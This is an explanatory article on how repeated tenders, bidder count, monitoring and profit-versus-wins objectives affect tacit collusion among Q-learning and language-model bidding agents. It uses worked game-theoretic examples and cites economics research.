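# Tacit collusion among learning bidding agents: how repeated competition and the choice between profit and wins shape markups

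## Repeated tenders, markups and bidders that learn

A tender is an auction among sellers, which economists also call a reverse auction. A buyer, such as a highway agency that needs a bridge repaired, describes the work and invites sealed bids. The contractor that bids the lowest price wins the contract at that price. This format suits small, uniform contracts where sellers differ only in price, and US defence procurement has historically spent at least $1 billion a year through auctions, as Tai notes in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (2026).

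Before bidding, each contractor estimates what the job will cost and adds a markup, usually given as a percentage of that cost. A contractor with a cost of 100 that bids 106 has a markup of 6 per cent. A higher markup earns more on each contract won but wins fewer contracts. How many fewer depends on what rivals bid, and a contractor that repeatedly meets the same rivals can learn something about their bidding from past tenders. Competing contractors can each use software to do this learning. *Potential AI-Driven Algorithmic Collusion and Influential Factors in Construction Bidding* (2024) found that such software drifted towards high bids in simulated construction tenders. In these simulations, frequent interaction helped the drift, a goal of maximising profit enabled it, and a goal of maximising the number of projects won hindered it.

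Collusion raises the bids when sellers compete for a contract, so the buyer pays too much. It lowers the bids when buyers compete for an item, as advertisers do for space on a web page, so the seller receives too little.

### Two contractors, one contract

In a simple example, two contractors, A and B, compete in one tender after another. Each has a cost of 100 and may bid any whole number from 101 to 110. The lower bidder wins the contract and earns its bid minus 100, and the other earns nothing. If the bids are equal, the contractors split the work and the profit evenly. The ceiling of 110 represents the buyer's reserve price, above which the buyer would cancel the tender.

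Tai simulates almost the same auction, with a cost of zero and seven permitted bids between 0 and 1. Both auctions are versions of Bertrand competition, the standard model of rivals setting prices for identical goods. In the variant relevant here, the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers tied at that price share them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) calls this all-or-nothing demand.

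| Bids in the round | A earns | B earns | A's profit if it alone bids one less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not permitted |
| Both 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 103 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both 106 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both 110 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose first that the contractors compete only once. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of bids from which neither contractor can gain by changing its own bid alone. Both bidding 101 is a strict equilibrium, because a contractor that bids higher loses the contract and earns nothing instead of 0.5. Both bidding 102 is only a weak equilibrium, because a contractor that cuts its bid to 101 still earns 1. When both bid the same amount at 103 or above, either can earn more by bidding one unit less. At the top of the range each contractor earns 5, ten times as much as at 101, but either could earn 9 by bidding 109, which would leave the other with nothing.

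The competitive level in this example is therefore a bid of 101 and a profit of 0.5 each. The remaining 1 per cent markup exists because bids must be whole numbers; with finer steps, the equilibrium would move closer to cost. Bids above the competitive level are called supra-competitive, however they arise.

When tenders are repeated, B can respond to A's bid of 109 in the next one. If the profit A then loses outweighs the extra 4 it gained by undercutting, both can keep bidding 110.

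### Collusion with and without an agreement

If the contractors talked to each other and agreed on 110, they would be an explicit cartel, even if they used software to do it. Bichler and colleagues mention a British case in which a cartel of online poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their Amazon prices.

Tacit collusion produces the same bids without any agreement or messages. A and B each bid 110 because each expects the other to respond if it bids lower, so 110 is the most profitable bid for each given how the other behaves. Tai notes that liability under US antitrust law generally depends on some "meeting of the minds". Two programs that only react to each other's past bids may never have one, which is why the American Antitrust Institute (2025) sees no consensus yet on whether existing law covers them.

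### Why a high price is not proof

An outsider who sees winning bids of 106 month after month cannot conclude that the contractors are colluding, even tacitly, because the outsider may be wrong about their costs. If A's cost is 100 and B's is 106, ordinary competition leads A to bid at or just below 106, and A's markup reflects only B's higher cost. Competing sellers can also charge a markup when their products differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which customers do not regard the two sellers' goods as identical, and the margin over cost there is about 47 per cent even in the one-round equilibrium.

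Better cost data would settle that much, but it would not explain why two contractors with costs of 100 keep bidding 106. Perhaps each has learned that the other will respond to a lower bid by cutting its own, or perhaps neither has discovered that bidding 105 would earn 5 while bidding 106 earns 3. Researchers call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion, terms that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also uses. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) sorts the experimental papers similarly, into those where algorithms learn to respond in kind to a rival's move and those where they make statistical mistakes, typically by treating a rival that is also learning as if its behavior were fixed.

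Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for high prices sustained by the threat of punishment. They illustrate why with Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms produced less than the one-round equilibrium amount, which pushes prices up, and the paper called this collusion. But algorithms that gave no weight to the future and had no memory of past choices restricted output even more. A seller with no memory cannot punish a rival for its past choices, so something other than a threat must have kept output down, probably poor learning.

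Other economists define the term by outcome. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for supra-competitive results that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to do so. This definition suits someone who cares mainly about what buyers pay. It is less useful for explaining why repeated meetings should raise bids, because high bids could come from threats, which more practice might entrench, or from mistakes, which it might correct.

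### Measuring the distance from competition

Markups from different simulations are hard to compare, since costs, demand and permitted prices all differ. Calvano and colleagues therefore rescale profit into what they call the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit here means average profit per firm. Joint-monopoly profit is what each firm would earn if a single owner ran them all. Δ is 0 when profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the joint-monopoly level. In the running example, a single owner would bid 110 and earn 10, or 5 per contractor. If both contractors bid 106, each earns 3, and Δ = (3 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5) ≈ 0.56.

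The buyer in the example always awards exactly one contract, so each extra unit on the winning bid adds one ninth to Δ. If A bids 109 and B bids 110, A earns 9 and B earns 0, for an average profit of 4.5. Δ is then 0.89, even though A has just undercut B. Δ measures how much the buyer overpays but doesn't show how the bidders divide the money.

A small Δ can arise without collusion. If both bidders bid 102, Δ is 0.11, but that pair of bids is still a (weak) one-round equilibrium. Similarly, in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest permitted price is enough to produce a Δ of about 12 per cent.

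### How a Q-learning bidder works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single decision-maker. It appeals to economists because a few parameters describe it completely, but Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms use it to set prices.

The program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, usually the pair of bids from the previous tender, and each column is a bid the program could make now. With ten permitted bids per contractor, the running example has 100 rows and 1,000 entries. An entry is a running estimate of the total profit, now and later, that follows from making that bid in that situation and choosing well from then on. A round goes like this:

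1. The program finds the row for the last round's bids.
2. It picks the bid with the highest entry in that row or, with a small probability, a bid at random.
3. It collects its profit and observes both bids, which determine the next row.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on profit in the next round relative to profit now. Tai uses α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. With that δ, earning 5 every round forever is worth 100 and earning 0.5 is worth 10, so entries in the tens are the right order of magnitude.

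Suppose both contractors bid 110 last time, and A's row for that situation holds 70 for a bid of 110 and 72 for a bid of 109. A bids 109, B stays at 110, and A earns 9. The highest entry in A's row for the new situation, "A bid 109, B bid 110", is 50. The experience is therefore worth 9 + 0.95 × 50 = 56.5, and the entry for 109 becomes 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 56.5 = 70.45. That is still above 70, so A would undercut again in the same situation. A second identical experience would lower the entry to about 69.06, making 110 A's preferred bid in that row.

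B's behaviour affects the rule only through the 50, which is low if the rounds after an undercut have tended to go badly. The rule has no term for a rival or a threat. If δ were zero, the 50 would drop out, and the entry for 109 would move towards 9 and the entry for 110 towards 5.

The random bids, known as exploration, are necessary because the table starts with arbitrary numbers and the program can correct only the entries it visits. Experimenters usually reduce exploration over time. In Tai's version, the probability of a random bid starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99995 each round, so it falls to one half after roughly 14,000 rounds and below 1 per cent after 100,000. While exploration lasts, each program's random bids disturb the other's learning. A lone Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy under suitable conditions, but two that compete have no such guarantee,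 because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to check afterwards whether their algorithms had settled and whether either could have done better.

### Bidders built on language models

A language-model bidder works from a written prompt instead of such a table. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the model receives a fresh prompt each period. The prompt contains an instruction in ordinary words to maximise the user's long-run profit, the cost of the product, a price ceiling, and a record of every seller's prices and the firm's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. The model explains its reasoning, writes down plans and insights for its next turn, and sets a price. Each call is a separate computation, so only those notes and the market record carry over from one period to the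 next. The model is not retrained between rounds and follows no schedule of random trial prices. Its earlier training on text allows it to price sensibly almost at once, but also makes its habits harder to trace to anything in the market itself.

### Three meanings of "frequent interaction"

The claim that frequent interaction encourages high bids can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

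*Meeting frequency* is the number of tenders that the same rivals face per unit of time. It works through the discount factor, δ. If a contractor values profit a year away at 95 per cent of profit today, monthly tenders imply a δ of about 0.996 from one round to the next, while a tender every five years implies 0.77. Rounds in a simulation have no set length in calendar time, so the experimenter chooses δ, sometimes with odd implications. Frick (2026) calculates in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a δ of 0.99 per half-hour gives profit a year away a weight on the order of 10⁻⁷⁷. A simulation can test the effect of meeting frequency only if δ varies, regardless of the number of rounds.

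*Accumulated rounds* are the past competitions from which a bidder has learned. At a middling setting, the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. In Frick's successful runs, a newer algorithm reached collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, which would take around six years at one price an hour. Two contractors who met in a tender every week would need more than 900 years to complete that many rounds. A construction bidder of this type would therefore have to learn in a simulator, and what it learned there may not carry over to real tenders. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down once the algorithms left the environment they had trained in.

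Another factor is *partner persistence*, whether a bidder keeps facing the same rival or draws a new one. If bidder A undercuts bidder B in one tender and faces a different rival in the next, B has no chance to respond, however soon the next tender comes and however experienced A is. In the sessions of Calvano and colleagues, the opponents stay the same until learning ends, so persistence is built in.

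For construction, *Potential AI-Driven Algorithmic Collusion* explains "frequent interactions" as "previous bidding competitions over time", which comes closest to accumulated rounds. If bids rise with the number of rounds, the cause could be that agents have had more time to develop retaliation, or that they explore less and so make fewer random low bids.

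## When frequent meetings make high bids sustainable

Suppose contractors A and B from the running example both bid the maximum of 110 as long as neither has ever bid lower, and bid the competitive 101 forever once either has. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. If B follows it, A has two profit streams to compare.

Let C be A's profit per tender while both cooperate at 110, D its profit in the one tender where it undercuts, and P its profit per tender once both compete at 101. Cooperating forever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which sums to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting now is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

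δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The numerator is A's immediate gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus C − P, the profit A gives up in each later tender. With C = 5, D = 9 and P = 0.5, δ must be at least 4/8.5, or about 0.47. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) derives a formula that gives the same figure for the mirror-image auction, where two buyers choose among ten bids and the higher bid wins. Finer bidding steps raise the threshold towards 1/2, the value that *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, obtains for two sellers who can undercut by an arbitrarily small amount.

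B's threat works only if B would carry it out, and B would, because once A bids 101, B can do no better than to bid 101 too. B also has no harsher penalty, since A can always earn at least 0.5 by bidding 101. So if δ is below 0.47, no other rule could keep both contractors at 110. Lower bids are a little easier to sustain, since 106 requires a δ of at least 0.44 and 103 requires at least 0.33.

When δ is high, the contractors can deter undercutting without retaliating permanently. At δ = 0.9, a single retaliatory tender at 101 costs A 4.5 in lost profit, worth 4.05 at the time of the undercut. This exceeds the 4 that A gained by undercutting, so both contractors could return to 110 immediately after that tender.

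### More bidders

Extra bidders make cooperation harder because each bidder has a smaller share of the profit to protect and can take more from the others by undercutting. In the example, a bidder that undercuts alone earns 9 no matter how many rivals it has.

| Bidders | Profit each at 110 | Profit each at 101 | Lowest δ that holds 110 | Longest gap between tenders at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
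| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 years |

If bidders can undercut each other by arbitrarily small amounts, the threshold for n bidders is 1 − 1/n. Ivaldi and colleagues use this formula to compare mergers. A merger from three firms to two lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.50, while a merger from five to four lowers it only from 0.80 to 0.75. They add that larger groups probably also find it harder to settle on a common price, though they know of little economic research on this.

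One impatient bidder can prevent the whole group from cooperating. In the same model, a firm cooperates only if its share of the joint profit is at least 1 − δ. Suppose two of three firms have a δ of 0.8. Each will settle for 20 per cent, which leaves up to 60 per cent for the third. The third firm then cooperates if its δ is at least 0.4. If it is less patient than that, no division of the profit satisfies all three.

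### From tenders per year to δ

If the annual interest rate is r and the contractors meet in f tenders a year, then

δ = e^(−r/f)

At 10 per cent interest, one tender a year gives a δ of 0.90 and monthly tenders give 0.99, both far above 0.47. Interest alone would stop A and B from holding 110 only if they met less often than once every seven and a half years. More frequent meetings make cooperation easier, but the interest rate rarely prevents cooperation between two contractors who already meet every year.

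Buyers have nonetheless tried to space contracts further apart. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract larger and delays the next one. Enlarging every contract by the same factor does not change the threshold, because D, C and P all grow by that factor. But a single exceptionally large contract makes undercutting more attractive, because the immediate gain grows while the later penalty stays the same. At δ = 0.9, A would undercut for a contract more than about ten times the usual size.

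Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, finds that collusive prices rise with the level of the discount factor but fall with its volatility.

The chance that the rival will not return is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose that after each tender B returns with probability q, and that otherwise A meets a newcomer who knows nothing of the past. What A earns after B has left does not depend on how A treated B, so those profits cancel out of the comparison. The condition is therefore the same as before, with q × δ in place of δ.

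With yearly tenders and an even chance of meeting again, the effective discount factor is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. This is too low for the contractors to sustain bids of 110, but they could still sustain bids of 106. Two tenders a year would raise the factor to about 0.48, just enough for 110. More frequent tenders cannot raise it above q, the chance of meeting again. Three bidders need a factor of 0.65, so no frequency is high enough if their group has only an even chance of meeting again.

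The assumption about newcomers matters because, if the buyer publishes every bid, a newcomer could look up A's record and punish A for what it did to B, provided contractors generally expected this of each other.

The condition for sustaining high bids therefore depends jointly on how often bidders meet and how persistently they face the same rivals, but not on how many rounds they have played. Two contractors in their first tender face the same threshold as two who have already bid in a thousand.

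### Undercuts that stay hidden

So far B has seen A's bid before the next tender. If B instead needs L tenders to find out, A earns D in each of them before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

In the two-bidder example, B would usually notice an undercut at once, because it would lose its half of the work. But if the buyer settles ties by lot and publishes the bids only later, B expects to lose half the tenders anyway, so a single loss doesn't prove an undercut. If tenders are monthly and B returns with probability 0.9 each time, the effective discount factor is 0.89 per tender. The contractors can then keep their bids at 110 if undercuts stay hidden for six tenders (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5), but not for seven.

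This limits how much frequent meetings can help sustain high bids. If the buyer releases all bids once a year, a contractor in monthly tenders can undercut up to 12 times before anyone finds out. At 10 per cent interest, the discount factor over those 12 tenders, δ^12, is 0.90, the same as for a single tender a year. Ivaldi and colleagues make the equivalent point that when firms sell every period but can change prices only occasionally, the deciding factor is how soon a rival can respond. They also note that sealed bids reveal less than an open descending auction, unless the auctioneer discloses all the bids afterwards.

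### When the evidence is noisy

In some markets, firms never learn for certain whether a rival has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that choose how much to produce and observe only the market price. The price falls when a rival overproduces, but also when demand is weak. Whenever it drops below a set trigger price, all the firms return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

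No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can infer that, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms carry out these price wars because, if they ignored low prices, each would profit by overproducing. Occasional price collapses therefore don't show that collusion has failed.

Ivaldi and colleagues work through a simpler version, due to Tirole, in which two firms set prices and each sees only its own sales. Demand sometimes vanishes for a period, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it, and it starts a price war either way. With δ at 0.9, their formulas imply that if demand vanishes in one period out of ten, price wars of two periods are long enough to deter undercutting, and they cost the firms about 15 per cent of the profit they could make if they trusted each other. If demand vanishes in three periods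 out of ten, the wars must last four periods and cost nearly half of that profit. If it vanishes more than half the time, no price war is long enough to deter undercutting.

Noise also changes the effect of meeting more often. When rivals observe each other perfectly, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting all affect cooperation in the same way. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the three because their effects differ when monitoring is imperfect.

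Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), describe how faster play can undermine cooperation in that earlier model. Evidence about the partners' behaviour arrives at random moments, so partners who act very often see at most one piece of it between decisions. If the evidence is good news, which suggests cooperation, they have nothing that could trigger a punishment, because usually no news arrives whether or not anyone has cheated. Cooperation then becomes impossible. If the evidence is bad news, limited cooperation survives.

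Their own result is more sweeping. Two firms sell identical goods, choose quantities and watch a noisy price. Collusion is impossible if three conditions hold together:

- price information arrives continuously, without sudden events
- the firms can respond to it quickly
- the price depends only on total output, so it carries no information about which firm overproduced

Colluding firms that decide every week must judge each week's price separately, so one unlucky week can start a price war. Firms that decide every fortnight can average the two weeks and forgive a bad week that follows a good one, which gives them the same deterrence with fewer false alarms. A longer period also makes cheating more profitable, but when periods are already short, the benefit of fewer false alarms is larger. Cooperation is therefore most profitable at some intermediate frequency, and profits fall back to the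 competitive level as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, as an example of this problem. The cartel was explicit, and its members met and talked, yet their first attempt to police themselves with a target price failed. They could see that the price was too low but could not establish who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. This worked better, even though members could observe the common price continuously and received the individual sales figures only once a month.

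How far this applies to tenders depends on what the bidders see. Green and Porter state that their assumption of imperfect information does not fit an industry with few, publicly announced transactions, such as one that awards contracts by sealed bid. The simple condition on δ fits better when a highway agency publishes its results, and more frequent tenders then help bidders sustain high bids. An advertiser that learns only whether it won an auction has much weaker evidence about its rivals.

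Patient bidders can sometimes sustain high bids despite imperfect information. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which noisy public signals can still support cooperation. The main condition is that cheating by one player must affect the signals differently from cheating by another. The winning bidder's name can meet this condition, although a common market price does not.

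### Taking turns to win

Bidders who learn only who won can cooperate by taking turns winning. In odd-numbered tenders, contractor A bids 109 and contractor B bids 110, and in even-numbered ones they swap. Each earns 9 in every second tender. If a contractor wins out of turn, both bid 101 from then on.

B is tempted to undercut A when it is A's turn to win. By bidding 108, B earns 8 at once but gives up 9 in the next tender and in every second one after that. Rotation holds if δ is at least 0.61, compared with 0.47 when both bid 110 and split the work. As the steps between bids shrink, the threshold for rotation approaches 0.62, the limit that Banchio and Skrzypacz derive. Rotation requires a higher δ than sharing because the contractor whose turn it is to lose earns nothing in that tender by cooperating, whereas a contractor that shares the work earns half the profit.

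Rotation therefore requires more patience but less information. It also depends heavily on the rival coming back, because a contractor that gives way today needs the rival to give way in a later tender. With yearly tenders and 10 per cent interest, the probability that the rival returns must be at least about 0.68.

Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn analysed this kind of collusion in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (2004), where bidders observe only the winner's identity. The bidders cannot pay each other, so they can compensate each other only with better prospects in later auctions.

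It is less obvious how bidders would agree on who goes first without talking. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest that they might bid symmetrically in the first auction, and then each winner would let the other win the next. Explicit cartels have a simpler solution. Green and Porter mention that a cartel of high-voltage switchgear makers used a "phases of the moon" system to decide who would bid low.

### A known last tender

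All of these schemes depend on another tender following. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that firms which do not expect to meet again cannot collude tacitly. If A and B know that the 20th tender is the last, neither can punish an undercut in it, so both bid 101. In the 19th, they know that the next tender will be competitive whatever they do, so a threat to compete in it deters nothing and both bid 101 again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier tender, back to the first.

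An uncertain ending has a very different effect. If each tender is followed by another with probability 0.95, the contractors also expect 20 tenders on average. But they never know that a tender is the last, and the effective discount factor is 0.95 before accounting for interest.

The backward argument assumes that the final tender has only one possible outcome. The example doesn't quite satisfy this, because it is also a (weak) one-round equilibrium for both contractors to bid 102. They could therefore end on 102 if nobody had undercut and on 101 otherwise. The reward for not undercutting is only half a unit of profit per tender, and finer bidding steps would make it smaller. But if the contractors are patient, it can support slightly higher bids just before the end, and those can support 110 a few tenders earlier.

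A Q-learning bidder of the kind described earlier could not reason backwards from the last tender in any case, because the rows of its table record the last pair of bids but not the number of tenders remaining.

### What bidders could do and what they learn

At a δ of 0.9, A and B could bid 110 forever. They could also hold 106, or bid 101 in every tender as if each were the last. All three are equilibria of the repeated game, and Ivaldi and colleagues stress that economists have no theory to predict which one an industry will reach. The condition on δ identifies the high bids that profit-seeking contractors could hold, if they somehow arrived there with the right expectations about each other. (Contractors rewarded for winning rather than for profit would need a different calculation.)

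Learning programs start with no such expectations. They would have to develop something like the trigger rule by trial and error, and their own experiments would interfere with cooperation. If each of two programs makes a random bid 1 per cent of the time, one of them will bid below 110 roughly once every 50 tenders. Under a grim trigger, the first such bid would end cooperation for good. Programs that still explore could sustain high bids through the threat of punishment only if the punishment were temporary.

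The thresholds also predict poorly how learners behave in different auctions. For buyers choosing among ten bids, the formulas of Banchio and Skrzypacz give a threshold of 0.47 when the winner pays its own bid and 0.53 when it pays the second-highest bid. Their Q-learners kept bids low in the first format but bid competitively in the second, a larger difference than the small gap between the thresholds would suggest.

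A result can also fit the theory without being evidence of collusion. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, finds that among learners without budget limits, the number of bidders predicts the seller's revenue better than any other factor. This fits the rising thresholds in the table, but in standard auction theory extra bidders raise revenue even when there is no collusion, and Rawat does not test whether the programs punish each other.

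## How a goal of profit or of wins changes the incentives

The condition on δ assumes that both contractors want profit. The two-contractor example suggests why trying to win as many projects as possible hindered collusion in *Potential AI-Driven Algorithmic Collusion and Influential Factors in Construction Bidding*. But the effect depends on how low the contractors may bid and whether both have the same goal.

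### Bidders that only count wins

Suppose contractors A and B each score 1 for winning a contract, 0.5 for splitting one and 0 for losing. Their scores add up to 1 on every tender, whatever the price. If both raise their bids from 101 to 110, neither gains, because each still scores 0.5.

However, whenever both bid the same amount above 101, A can raise its score from 0.5 to 1 by bidding one less. B cannot punish A for this later, because A can secure at least half of every future win by bidding 101. In the formula (D − C)/(D − P), C and P are both 0.5 and D is 1, so δ would have to be 1 to deter undercutting. A contractor that gives later wins even slightly less weight than present ones will undercut.

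More elaborate schemes fail too. Each contractor can secure half of all future wins, and each tender has only one winner, so neither can expect more than half. A's expected share of future wins therefore does not depend on what it does today, and it should try to win today's tender. If the contractors tried to take turns, the one due to lose would do better by bidding 101. Game theorists call this kind of contest constant-sum. The argument also covers larger groups, because each of n contractors can secure at least 1/n of the wins.

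For a program that learns by trial and error, the two goals also differ in how clearly they reward a lower bid. When both programs bid 110, a profit-seeker that undercuts by one unit raises its immediate profit by 80 per cent. The gain is 33 per cent at 103 and zero at 102. A win-counter doubles its score by undercutting at every level above 101. High bids that persist only because neither program has learned the benefit of undercutting should therefore be rarer among win-counters, at least in this example.

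### Bids below cost

Bidding stops at 101 only because the example permits nothing lower. If bids could go as low as 95, two contractors that seek only wins would both bid 95 and lose 5 on each contract they won. With no minimum bid, the game has no equilibrium, since either contractor can always undercut the other.

An owner who gives a program this goal therefore needs to limit the program's losses, for instance by setting a minimum markup, and that limit then determines the price. If both owners forbid bids below 106, both programs bid 106 and the profit gain Δ is 0.56, although the programs are competing as hard as they can. An outsider could easily mistake this for collusion. The owners still have the usual incentive to undercut each other, since the first to lower its minimum to 105 would win every contract.

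### Profit plus a bonus for winning

Most goals lie between profit alone and wins alone. Suppose each contractor maximises profit plus a bonus w for each contract won, with half the bonus for half the work. A winning bid b is then worth b − 100 + w, which equals b − (100 − w), so the bonus has the same effect on bidding as reducing the cost by w.

With both bidding 110, each contractor gets C = 5 + w/2. Undercutting gives D = 9 + w, and competing at 101 gives P = 0.5 + w/2. The condition for sustaining 110 becomes

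δ ≥ (8 + w)/(17 + w)

With a win bonus of w = 40, undercutting gains a contractor 24 immediately. Retaliation at 101 then costs it only 4.5 per tender, the same as without a bonus, because it still collects half the bonus while the two compete. The threshold therefore rises towards 1 as w grows, and the limiting case is a contractor that values only wins.

This changes if contractors may bid below cost. Competition then drives bids down to 101 − w, where each contractor's payoff, bonus included, is only 0.5. A grim trigger that falls back to this level sustains 110 if

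δ ≥ (8 + w)/(17 + 2w)

which never exceeds 0.5.

| Bonus w | Lowest δ if no bid may go below 101 | Competitive bid if below-cost bids are allowed | Lowest δ if below-cost bids are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 101 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 91 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 61 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row also describes a contractor that maximises revenue, since revenue is profit plus the cost of 100.

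With a floor on bids, the contractors' patience and the chance that they meet again matter much more. With yearly tenders and 10 per cent interest, two profit-seekers can hold their bids at 110 if each believes the chance that the other will return is at least 0.52. With a bonus of 40 and a floor of 101, that chance must be at least 0.93.

Without the floor, a bonus for winning need not prevent collusion. It lowers the price the buyer pays if the contractors compete, but it also makes competition a greater threat to them. That threat may not be very credible, however, because at a bid of 61 the owner loses 39 in real money on every contract and might switch the program off before the rival has learned anything from the losses.

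Economists have found the same pattern in models of managers who receive a bonus for sales. *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) studies two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Their managers need a discount factor of at least 9/17, or about 0.53, to collude, with or without equal sales bonuses. *Sales-Based Compensation and Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Lee and Turner, 2023) extends the result to firms that set prices for differentiated products. In both models, however, a bonus lowers the collusive price, because managers want the extra sales that a lower price brings. In the running example, the buyer always wants exactly one contract, so colluding contractors bid 110 whatever the bonus.

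Rewarding sales can even help collusion when firms have different costs. In Lee and Turner's model, the less efficient firm gets a small share of the collusive business, so it is more tempted to undercut. Managers who care only about revenue ignore costs, which removes this source of disagreement. Owners can gain from rewarding sales if the weight on sales is large enough to make managers collude but too small to lower their prices much.

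### One win-counter against one profit-seeker

Now suppose A seeks wins while B seeks profit, and 101 is again the lowest permitted bid. B would share the work at 110 if δ were 0.47 or more, but the arrangement fails because A would undercut at any δ below 1.

A and B can still collude on uneven terms, because A wants wins and B wants profit. Suppose they split the work at 110 in odd-numbered tenders, and in even-numbered ones A bids 101 and B lets it win. A then gets three quarters of the wins instead of half, and B earns an average of 2.5 per tender instead of 0.5. The buyer pays 105.5 on average. If any departure from this pattern leads both to bid 101 from then on, the pattern holds when δ is about 0.72 or higher.

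Collusion is therefore still possible in theory when one program maximizes wins instead of profit. But B has to accept a quarter of the work, and the two programs would have to discover an alternating pattern, which is less obvious than matching each other's high bids. The arrangement also depends on the bid floor. If A could bid 99, it would win every contract against a rival that never bids below cost, so A would gain nothing from colluding.

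A smaller difference in goals can also prevent equal sharing. Suppose below-cost bids are allowed and A has a bonus of 10, while B has none. In a competitive round, B bids 101 and A wins the whole contract at 100. That is worth 10 to A, the same as half the work at 110, so the threat of returning to competition doesn't deter A from undercutting. If both had the bonus, a discount factor δ of 0.49 would be enough to sustain equal sharing. Similarly, Lee and Turner prove that when firms have equal costs, unequal weights on sales always raise the discount factor needed for collusion.

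### Why an owner might reward sales

The economist John Vickers showed in 1985 that competition can give an owner who wants profit a reason to set a manager, or a program, a different goal. In his model, two firms sell an identical good. Each owner may offer its manager a bonus per unit sold, and the managers then choose how much to produce.

Lambertini and Trombetta restate the model with general formulas. Suppose each unit costs 100 to make and the market price is 160 minus the total number of units sold.

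| Managers' goals | Price | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 120 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A's manager has a sales bonus | 115 | 450 | 225 |
| Both managers have a sales bonus | 112 | 288 | 288 |

In the first row, each firm makes 20 units. If A's owner offers a bonus of 15 per unit, A's manager makes 30. B's manager knows this and cuts production to 15, because making more would only lower the price. This cut raises A's profit. B's owner has the same incentive to offer a bonus. When both offer their best bonus, which is now 12 per unit, each firm makes 24 units and both owners earn less than if neither had offered one. If the game repeats, the owners can escape this prisoner's dilemma by tacitly agreeing not to offer bonuses, which requires a δ of at least 25/81, or about 0.31.

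Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reach a similar result with pay based on a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. In the example above, the bonus of 12 corresponds to a weight of 0.88 on profit and 0.12 on revenue. A monopolist has no incentive to distort its manager's goal because it has no rival to influence, and the incentive fades as the number of firms becomes very large.

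The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. When firms set prices for differentiated products, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want to discourage sales. If one firm's manager is known to charge high prices, the other's can safely raise prices too. When both owners discourage sales, prices rise above the usual competitive equilibrium and both firms earn more. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also finds that owners' choice of incentives for managers moves firms closer to perfect competition when firms set quantities, but closer to collusion when they set prices.

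A tender is price competition for an identical good, so Vickers's argument gives A's owner little reason to reward wins. If A had a bonus of 10 and B had none, A would win every single-round tender at 100 and make no profit, whereas without the bonus it would have earned 0.5. Owners may still choose such goals for other reasons. Lee and Turner mention that good measures of profit may be unavailable and managers may value the prestige of running a large business. They cite a 2019 survey of large US companies in which 91 per cent tied executive pay to profit and 49 per cent tied it to sales.

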